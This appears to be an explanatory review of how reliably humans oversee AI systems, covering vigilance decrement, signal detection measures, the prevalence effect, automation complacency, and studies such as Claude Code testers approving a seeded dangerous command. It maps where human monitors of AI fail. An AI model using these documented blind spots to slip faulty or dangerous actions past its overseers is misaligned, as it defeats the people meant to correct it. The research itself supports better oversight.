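# Reliability of human overseers of AI systems under stress and low motivation

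## What does an overseer do, and how is reliability measured?

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person to watch an AI system and step in when it errs. Hospitals, software companies and firms that test automated cars use it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk. Oversight depends on that person noticing faults and acting on them, even late in a long shift or under pressure. Researchers have studied similar jobs in aviation, nuclear power and factory inspection for decades. Research on people who supervise AI is much newer, and it is not certain how far the older findings apply to them.

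*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Under this definition, an organisation deliberately assigns and trains particular people to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) applies a similar test, requiring human involvement to have a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which someone who approves every output unchanged would fail.

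### Three overseers

Many hospitals run software that scores patients for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which every hour of delay in treatment matters. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts a clinician, who examines the patient and confirms or dismisses the alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates one sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model raised about six false alerts for every true one, and it raised no alert in 38% of the stays that involved sepsis. The clinician therefore has to reject many false alerts and notice sick patients the software misses.

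*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that silencing repeat sepsis alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but the share of correct alerts would stay low. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that many trainee doctors find such alerts disruptive and unhelpful. Yet the clinician's response may matter a good deal. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not randomise response times, so other differences between the patients may explain part of that gap.

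The second overseer is a software developer working with a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on the developer's computer. In manual mode, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asks the developer to approve or refuse a command before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. The company also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they were in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the figure while promoting an automatic alternative to manual approval.

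A safety driver sits at the wheel of an automated car and takes over when the car makes a mistake. Almost nothing happens for most of the shift, but when something does, the driver may have only a second or two to react. A coding agent can wait for its overseer's answer, while the car keeps moving. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of a similar job, in which watching over a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander and the oversight would fail.

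### Monitoring and intervention

Gaube and colleagues split the overseer's job into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention depends on the overseer's authority, skill and willingness to act, and on whether a suitable action is feasible at that moment.

One of their examples is an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist monitors by noticing that the tool has marked healthy tissue, and intervenes by rewriting the report. The radiologist can fail by missing the error, or by seeing it and leaving the report alone, perhaps because the hospital gives radiologists no authority to change it. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* uses an imaginary hospital to illustrate that a doctor's approval does not by itself make an AI diagnosis more accurate, though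 it may make patients trust the diagnosis more.

An overseer can also notice an error but intervene too late. Passi and Singh (2026) note in *The Oversight Fallacy* that AI agents move fast and can act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can cascade. A developer may quickly notice that an agent has deleted the wrong files but still be too late to save them.

Some oversight takes place over longer periods. Engineers may watch for a decline in a model's performance over weeks and retrain it, and compliance officers may check whether its use still meets the rules. Research on stress and motivation applies mostly to people who judge individual outputs or actions as they arrive.

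### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, which a broken stop button does not provide. The second is epistemic access, which means understanding the situation well enough to know that a risk exists and which action would reduce it. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which a severely sleep-deprived person may lack. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job. EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) also lists fitting intentions and expertise among its requirements for the operator.

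Stress, poor training and low motivation affect different sets of conditions. The table below draws on Sterz and colleagues' scheme of which factors help or hinder each condition. Their scheme counts training and motivation as factors that help, so the last two columns show which conditions lose support when an overseer lacks them.

| Condition | Exhaustion | Time pressure | Lack of training | Low motivation |
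|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to act | | weaker | weaker | |
| Understanding | weaker | weaker | weaker | weaker |
| Self-control | weaker | | weaker | weaker |
| Will to do the job | weaker | | weaker | weaker |

These judgements come from theory and earlier research, and no single experiment tested the whole scheme. An overseer can be bored and still have a working stop button, or be hurried and still care a great deal about the outcome. In practice, more training will not help someone who has only a fraction of a second to press the button. Because all four problems can weaken understanding, a missed fault is not enough on its own to identify the cause.

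Job design also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to features of good work, such as a stimulating task that helps people stay attentive. It suggests that satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, but notes that design may not stop people with conflicting interests.

### Measuring detection

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory is a way of analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence, and psychologists first used it to study perception, such as how well listeners hear faint tones. In oversight, faulty outputs look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but a few faulty outputs look fine and a few correct ones look suspicious. The overseer intervenes whenever an output looks more suspicious than some threshold.

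Every decision then has one of four results. If the output is faulty, intervening is a hit and letting it through is a miss. If the output is sound, intervening is a false alarm and letting it through is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs on which the overseer intervenes, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs on which they do.

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are faulty, and an overseer has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

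| | Overseer intervenes | Overseer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty outputs | 80 hits | 20 misses |
| 9,900 sound outputs | 495 false alarms | 9,405 correct rejections |

Only 80 of the overseer's 575 interventions, about 14%, are justified. This is because faults are rare, so 5% of the 9,900 sound outputs is far more than 80% of the 100 faulty ones. Rarity had the same effect on the sepsis model's alerts, of which 14.5% were correct when sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays.

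Hits and false alarms depend partly on how well the overseer can tell faulty from sound outputs and partly on how readily the overseer intervenes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas that separate the two:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 5% gives −1.64. For the overseer in the example, d' is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and c is −½(0.84 − 1.64), or about 0.4.

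The first measure, d', is sensitivity, which is how far apart faulty and sound outputs are in the overseer's impression of them. At zero, the overseer cannot tell them apart. (Medical papers often use "sensitivity" for the hit rate, a different quantity.) The second measure, c, is the response criterion. At zero, the overseer favors neither intervening nor letting outputs pass. A negative value means the overseer tends to intervene, and a positive value, such as 0.4, means the overseer tends to let outputs pass. Some authors omit the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

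The separation matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov report that in 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. They disagreed partly because they required different amounts of evidence. The remedy was to have radiologists first read every image with a low threshold, then reread the positive ones with a high threshold. That case involved no automation, but the same reasoning applies to people who check AI.

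The formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of output. If this assumption is false, d' shifts with the overseer's criterion. Simple yes-or-no decisions are not enough to test the assumption.

### Why simpler measures mislead

The obvious measure of an overseer's reliability is the percentage of correct decisions. The table below compares the overseer from the example with three others who review the same 10,000 outputs.

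| Overseer | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Decisions correct | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 80 | 20 | 495 | 94.9% | 2.5 |
| Same sensitivity, stricter criterion | 56 | 44 | 99 | 98.6% | 2.5 |
| Intervenes 575 times at random | 6 | 94 | 569 | 93.4% | 0 |
| Never intervenes | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 0 |

The person who does nothing gets the highest score, because sound outputs are so common that letting them pass accounts for nearly all of it, and missing 100 faults lowers it by only one percentage point. The stricter overseer also scores higher than the one in the example, despite missing more than twice as many faults. The stricter overseer raises 396 fewer false alarms but misses 24 more faults. Whether this is a better result depends on how bad each kind of error is, which neither d' nor c measures.

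The problem can arise even when faults are not rare. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people who take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One gets 84% right and the other 74%, yet both have a d' of 2.0, because the second person is much more willing to say "old". *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports a similar result for an older kind of automation, a target recognition aid. Participants were 81% accurate with an aid that raised few false alarms and 82% accurate with one that raised many, but their response bias differed between the two. The size of that difference depended on whether the experimenters had told them about the aid's own bias.

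Override rates, the share of outputs that an overseer rejects or changes, are easy to collect but no more informative. The overseer in the example and the one who acts at random both intervene 575 times. A low rate may mean that the system is good or that nobody is checking. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve single commands by reflex. That is plausible, but the gap may also arise because most commands are probably safe and plans leave more to disagree about. The rate also depends on how people choose to supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let more actions through without checking each one, but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual.

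Review times have the same weakness, because an approval after two seconds may come from an expert who knows the command or from someone who did not read it. Sterz and colleagues accept that a worker who hits a robot's stop button in a split second can be overseeing it effectively.

To measure reliability, an evaluator has to know which outputs were faulty, including those the overseer approved, but in ordinary work these faults may not be discovered for months, if ever. Evaluators can instead deliberately place known faults in the work, called seeded errors, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. They also need the overseer's responses to sound outputs. Anthropic published a hit rate of 13.6% for its testers but no false-alarm rate, so the result is consistent with very different abilities to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If the testers also refused 13.6% of safe commands,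 their d' was zero and they could not tell the two apart. If they refused 3%, the rate among ordinary users, their d' was about 0.8. If they refused one safe command in a thousand, it was about 2, and they missed dangerous commands mainly because they were extremely reluctant to refuse anything. The result is alarming in any of these cases, but clearer warnings might help testers who could not recognize danger and might do little for those who were reluctant to refuse.

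*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, calls for tests of this fuller kind, which would show whether people use an algorithm's advice when it is good and correct it when it is poor. Some experiments with AI already apply signal detection theory. In *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, participants checked information that an AI system had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and the way it appeared during the task affected how well they found errors.

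Reliability is harder to measure when faults are rare. If 1% of outputs are faulty, an overseer who reviews 500 will see about five faults, so missing one lowers the measured hit rate by about 20 percentage points. Evaluators also have to agree on what counts as a fault. That is fairly simple for a wrong diagnosis, but *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) points out that anyone testing whether overseers can detect unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness.

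Overseers also have to act on what they detect. A developer who recognises a dangerous command can refuse it with a click, so one record captures both the judgement and the act. A safety driver can notice a hazard and still crash, so a test has to record both when the driver noticed the hazard and whether the car stopped in time.

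## Why do overseers miss rare errors, and miss more as time passes?

An overseer of a mostly reliable AI system spends nearly all of a shift looking at outputs that need no intervention. Psychologists call watching for rare signals vigilance, and they began to study it because of wartime radar. British aircrews searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more radar blips as their watch went on, although they had extensive training and strong reasons to care. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating the cause for the Royal Air Force.

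### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth built a simple laboratory imitation of the radar operator's job, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 moves, the pointer skipped a step, and participants had to report the skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours separated by a 30-minute break.

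Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies. People who took a break recovered fully. In another version, participants also had to wait for instructions by telephone, which made them worse at the task overall. But when a call came after an hour urging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. Mackworth also told some participants to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but this made no difference.

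Other laboratories found the same decline, but at different detection rates. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three of them. In one, the share of signals detected falls from about 85% to about 75%, while in the other two it starts at around 70% and ends slightly above 50%.

Researchers have since confirmed this decline, now called the vigilance decrement, many times, mostly in tasks without automation, and have revised its timing. Detection usually stops falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss comes in the first 15. The decline starts sooner in hard tasks. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) describes a task in which people watch a stream of pictures for the few that stay on the screen for 1.12 seconds instead of 0.8, and their detection drops within three minutes. The smooth curve of the decline is partly a product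 of averaging. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) notes that individuals often do not follow it, and that some experiments find no decline at all.

Detection declines during a watch, but the size of the decline is less certain. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and found that the decline was small when the signal was stationary and larger when it moved. Teichner attributed the larger decline to tired eyes, but also concluded that none of the available studies was really acceptable. Most gave participants little practice, and few established how well people could detect the signal before the watch began.

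People also detect fewer signals when items arrive faster, and their detection falls more steeply over time, even if the share of items that are signals stays the same. If this carries over to AI oversight, an overseer who sees 30 correct outputs a minute will do worse at catching errors than one who sees five.

### Exhaustion, boredom or opportunity cost

Psychologists disagree about why detection falls. Supporters of overload theories argue that looking for a faint signal on a nearly empty display is hard work that drains a limited supply of attention, which people cannot quickly restore. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* also describes this view, that long watches are stressful and demanding in themselves. In support, several experiments found a steeper decline when the task was harder, and one found that sleep loss made the decline worse.

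According to underload theories, people miss more errors over time because a monotonous task bores them, so they carry it out mindlessly or think about something else. Participants do report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on. In some experiments, they also perform better when they are given a second task or when the main one is made more varied, which is hard to explain if the problem is exhaustion.

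Both could be right if a task can demand either too much or too little. In one experiment, performance fell over time under low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load. A later experiment did not clearly reproduce this result, so the idea that moderate load prevents the decline remains tentative.

Under the opportunity-cost model, people unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing to watch against whatever else they could do with their attention. Their supply of attention does not run down, but an hour without a signal makes watching look like a poor use of it. This fits the effect of Mackworth's telephone call well, since a message can make the task seem more worthwhile but cannot refill an exhausted supply. However, the call was also an interruption, and interruptions help even without encouragement. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly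 reduced the decline. Motivation also seems to explain only part of the decline, since rewards during a watch improve performance only briefly.

Some researchers combine the exhaustion and opportunity-cost theories, suggesting that the brain holds energy reserves and draws on them only when a task seems worth the effort. Nobody has shown that these reserves cause the decline. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single theory will explain every case, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause as an open question. The cause matters when designing an overseer's job, because a second task that helps a bored overseer could make an overloaded one perform worse.

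### What changes in the overseer's decisions

A fall in detection can come from lower sensitivity, a stricter response criterion or lapses in which the overseer does not attend at all. The overseer in the earlier example, with a d' of 2.5 and a c of 0.4, catches about 80% of faults. The hit rate is the share of the normal curve below d'/2 − c. If the overseer starts to demand more evidence, so that c rises to 1.0 while d' stays at 2.5, d'/2 − c falls from 0.85 to 0.25 and the hit rate falls to about 60%.

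The table shows two other ways to arrive at the same hit rate, again for 10,000 outputs of which 100 are faulty.

| Overseer | Faults caught | False alarms | Measured d' | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80 | about 500 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Stricter criterion | 60 | about 120 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Lower sensitivity | 60 | about 1,450 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Ignores a quarter of outputs | 60 | about 370 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

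The hit rate cannot distinguish the last three overseers, but their false alarms differ widely. For the overseer who ignores a quarter of the outputs, the formulas give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, even though this person judges the other outputs as well as ever.

Researchers have argued about these possibilities since 1963, when two teams applied signal detection theory to vigilance and reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that sensitivity fell. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed a compromise, that sensitivity fell only when items came quickly and people had to compare each one with their memory of a standard. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority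 of them, across many kinds of task.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of this loss of sensitivity was an illusion. People in a typical vigilance experiment raise almost no false alarms. If they become more cautious about reporting a signal, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall, so the formulas show a loss of sensitivity even though sensitivity hasn't changed.

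To test this, researchers asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the other, a few named animals without four legs, which are easier to mistake for a target. When the researchers counted every response, sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups. When they compared only the targets with the similar animals, people had become more cautious but no less able to tell the two apart.

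Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that this kind of experiment is unsuitable for separating sensitivity from bias. A later replication attempt, *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019), succeeded with corrected measures of signal detection but not with the traditional ones. Because the result depends on the choice of formula, a better experiment would be more useful than further debate about the formulas.

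One better method is to vary the signal's strength and plot how often people report it at each strength, which gives a psychometric curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve toward stronger signals, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its top, because people who aren't paying attention miss even obvious signals.

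In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared the psychometric curves of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual task. In the last block, participants had a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses.

The loss of sensitivity has not held up well in later work. Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, ran a vigilance task online with 129 people, who judged whether the gap between two marks exceeded a set width. Comparing the first four minutes with the last four, they found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter criterion, but only anecdotal evidence of lower sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* applied the method to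 existing data from 553 people on a different task, and again found support for lapses and a stricter criterion. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, reached the same conclusion.

Sensitivity may still fall in some jobs, particularly fast ones that rely on memory, but the evidence for lapses and growing caution is now stronger. None of these participants was checking an AI system. If AI overseers have similar lapses, they could miss obvious faults as well as subtle ones, because they would not be paying attention.

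### Why rarity itself causes misses

People may grow more cautious about reporting signals during a watch because they learn how rare signals are. Before a vigilance experiment, participants usually practise with many more signals than they will see in the real session, so they start out expecting too many and report fewer as they adjust. The psychologist Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this explanation.

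People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, even when they haven't been watching for long. This is called the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to it in 2005 with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, and later reported the same effect in newly trained airport screeners.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect in people who label images for training AI. Their task is close to oversight because they look for rare cases in a long stream, but they do not correct an AI system's decisions.

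The researchers first reanalysed two experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous ("blasts") or non-cancerous. The students practised with feedback and then worked without it. In one experiment, 39 students saw blocks in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were blasts. In the other, 57 students started with blocks that were 50% blasts, then one group moved to 10% and the other to 90%. In both experiments, when blasts were rarer, students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts.

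The experimenters told the students the share of blasts before each block, so surprise does not explain the misses. The students were not necessarily careless either. When blasts are rare, answering "no" in doubtful cases raises the share of correct answers, even though it is a bad way to find cancer.

### Why more reviewers may not help

A natural response is to have several people check each item and take a majority vote. Suppose each reviewer has a probability p of recognising a blast, independently of the others. The probability that at least two out of three recognise it is

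p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each reviewer catches 80% of blasts, a majority vote of three catches 89.6%. But the students at 10% prevalence caught only 48.9%, and at that rate a majority of three would catch 48.4% and a majority of seven 47.6%. Adding reviewers makes a majority vote less accurate when each reviewer is wrong more than half the time, and improves it only when each is right more than half the time.

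Epping and colleagues tested majority voting on the students' data. They drew seven judgements at random for each image, took the majority answer and repeated the process 100 times. At 10% prevalence, the majority missed more blasts than the average individual did, and the miss rate rose as they added judgements. Voting reduced misses at 25% and 50% prevalence.

Real reviewers are not independent either. When faults are rare, all reviewers become more inclined to say there is no fault, so they tend to miss the same items. This correlation limits the value of extra reviewers even when each one is right more often than not. If a company assigns three people to approve an AI agent's actions and all three rarely see a fault, it may get much less protection than the formula predicts.

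### Changing what reviewers see

The second part of the study was a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete to label medical images. First place in each contest paid $30. About a third of the images had known answers, and users received feedback on those. The researchers set the share of blasts at either 20% or 50% among the images with feedback, and kept it at 20% among the rest. They also asked some users for a yes-or-no answer and others for a probability.

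When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, users missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts in the other images and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the healthy cells. When 50% of the feedback images showed blasts, users missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although the proportion of blasts in the other images was the same. This is consistent with users applying a less strict criterion for calling a cell a blast.

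The contest rules may explain part of this. Only the images with feedback counted towards the prizes for yes-or-no answers. A user who always said "no" would have scored 80% when a fifth of those images were blasts, but only 50% when half were. The balanced images therefore changed users' incentives as well as what they expected to see. An employer who seeds known errors into an overseer's work without rewarding detection might get a smaller effect.

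Probability answers made another correction possible. The researchers compared users' probabilities with the correct answers on the feedback images, and then adjusted their probabilities on the rest:

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Here p is the original probability and f the corrected one. α stretches or compresses the probabilities, and β moves them all up or down. When 20% of the feedback images were blasts, adjusting each user's answers separately increased the individual miss rate to about 60%. Averages of nine adjusted answers were still much too low. Of the cells that a group rated roughly 29–43% likely to be blasts, about 75% were.

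When the researchers applied the formula to the group averages, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Groups of nine who gave yes-or-no answers under the same feedback missed 28%. So the group had noticed something suspicious about many of the blasts it was missing, but yes-or-no answers didn't record those suspicions.

This is good evidence that errors on rare events depend on how an organisation arranges the work, but it comes from one image task and from volunteers who chose to compete. The correction also requires items with known answers. A hospital may be able to collect these for blood cells, but they are harder to collect for the actions of an AI agent, which can go wrong in ways nobody has seen before.

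### Do laboratory studies exaggerate the problem?

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters give people a dull, artificial monitoring task and then observe their performance decline. Skilled workers with real responsibilities might do much better.

Some findings support this. Teichner cites two studies in which practice considerably reduced the share of missed signals. In a 1981 experiment, people who practised for several hundred trials, until detection became automatic, showed no decline over time. People also do better when they control the pace of the task, as a developer reviewing a coding agent's plans often can. Several experiments with complex displays, where a signal could appear in any of 6 to 36 places, found little or no decline over several hours.

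Although performance stayed steady in the experiments with complex displays, people missed many signals from the start. Evidence from outside the laboratory also counts against Hancock's argument. The radar operators who prompted Mackworth's research were trained, motivated and in real danger. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites studies of automated driving in which drivers got worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions, and similar results from surveillance and military monitoring.

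The objection therefore makes it less likely that Mackworth's curve applies to every overseer, but we should still expect overseers to miss errors. A safety driver in an automated car does a job much like the classic watch, and the driving studies apply directly to that job. A developer who approves commands between other tasks may never sit through a long, uneventful watch. For that developer, the prevalence effect is a more likely problem, because it depends on how rarely dangerous commands appear and can occur even in a short session.

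## Why do people check a reliable system less?

Mackworth's participants had to find every signal themselves. A person overseeing an AI more often checks work that the system has already done, and usually done correctly. The overseer learns from that record, and after several hundred correct outputs, checking the next one can seem pointless.

Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. For example, a safety driver might look at a phone because the car has handled the same road fifty times. Automation bias means following a system's advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, as when a doctor sends a patient home because the sepsis score is low, although the patient looks ill.

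Researchers also sort the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where the overseer fails to act on a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, where the overseer does something wrong because the system recommended it. Complacency mostly leads to omission errors, while automation bias can lead to either. The doctor in the example makes an omission error, while a doctor who treats a healthy patient because of a false alert makes a commission error.

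*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Students monitored instruments, and some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

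Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argue that complacency and automation bias both come from how people distribute their attention. When a system has a good record and other work is waiting, people pay less attention to the underlying information, such as the instruments or the patient. A complacent person does not look at it, while a person with automation bias may look at too little of it, or look without taking it in, because the system has already supplied an answer. If nothing bad happens, the person learns that it is safe to check less and pays even less attention. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect.

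Their evidence comes from older automation, mainly in aviation and process control. They found both problems in experts as well as novices and concluded that practice alone does not remove complacency. If their account is right, people should be most complacent when other tasks compete for their attention.

### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993, in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulator, in four 30-minute sessions. In the first experiment, participants had to keep a marker on a target, manage fuel and monitor engine gauges at the same time. An automated system detected and corrected most malfunctions on the gauges, and participants had to step in when it missed one.

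For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For the others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants with variable automation caught 82% of its failures, compared with 33% for those with constant automation. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them in the first experiment because the other two tasks took their attention. Constant reliability there seems to have let people settle into checking less often, while changes in reliability kept giving them a reason to look.

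The automation in these experiments failed several times in every session. Many AI systems fail much less often, so an overseer with nothing else to do could still miss faults because of the vigilance decrement.

### When is less checking a mistake?

Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures do not prove complacency. Suppose each fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds, and an overseer checks the gauge every 30 seconds and never misreads it. The overseer will catch only a third of the faults, because the rest come and go between checks. Catching all of them would take three times as many checks, and each check takes time from other work. If faults on that gauge are rare or minor and mistakes in the other work are serious, checking every 30 seconds may be the better choice. If the automation never failed, it would be best not to check the gauge at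 all.

An overseer checks too little only if they check less often than the optimal rate. That rate depends on how often the system fails, how long a fault stays visible, how much harm a missed fault does and what the overseer neglects while checking. Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers had accused people of complacency without working out this rate.

This is a good objection to the 1993 experiment. Participants with variable automation showed that it was possible to catch more failures, but not that it was worth the extra attention. Later researchers tried to set a standard for how much checking was needed. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) used a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers worked out which readings a person had to inspect to verify each diagnosis, and found that participants typically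 inspected fewer. However, full verification could be more than the optimal amount of checking.

The objection also assumes that overseers know roughly how often the system fails. They mostly learn this from the failures they notice. An overseer who catches 39% of faults and never hears about the others will think the system fails less than half as often as it does. If they check only as often as that estimate warrants, they will check too little, and their experience will not correct the error.

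Optimal sampling may explain why someone did not look at a gauge, but not why someone with the right answer in front of them gives it up for the system's wrong one. Several recent experiments with AI have found errors of the second kind.

Faults get through whether or not the overseer divided attention sensibly, but the employer's remedy depends on which was the case. If overseers already use their attention well, telling them to be more attentive will not help much, and the employer may have to take other tasks away from them instead.

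### Programmers who oversee a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand in. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. They had to run an automated check, which the code had to pass. The instructions warned that this check covered only basic functions.

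The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two it failed the automated check, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two it passed the check but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements.

Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects for which the researchers had a result (28 of 71). The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so it depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so their confidence was a poor indicator of whether the code worked.

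In most cases the participants did check the code, so complacency is not a simple explanation for the defects they missed. The table shows how far they got before they missed a defect.

| What happened | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
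| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance would not be zero. General checks take effort and feel like oversight, but to find this error a participant also had to work out what could be wrong.

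Lack of skill may explain some of these misses. The six beginners fixed about 17% of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them. Low stakes may explain other misses. One participant said the tasks did not seem important enough to check closely, and Moray and Inagaki might call checking such tasks less closely a sensible use of attention.

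The experiment also differs from the classic studies because the agent was unreliable. It produced faulty code in four of six tasks, but only two of those failures were visible. Dissanayake and colleagues did not compare a reliable agent with an unreliable one, so they cannot show that a good record made people check less. Their interviews with 12 other regular AI users provide some evidence of that. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

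Participants had some sense of how carefully they had worked. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. They also spent longer on defects they fixed (10.8 minutes) than on those they missed (5.8 minutes). Some of that extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not show that making people spend longer would improve their detection.

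### Why a visible failure did little to restore scrutiny

If people check less because a system seems to work, seeing it fail should make them check more. Interviewees in the same study described this. One became more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

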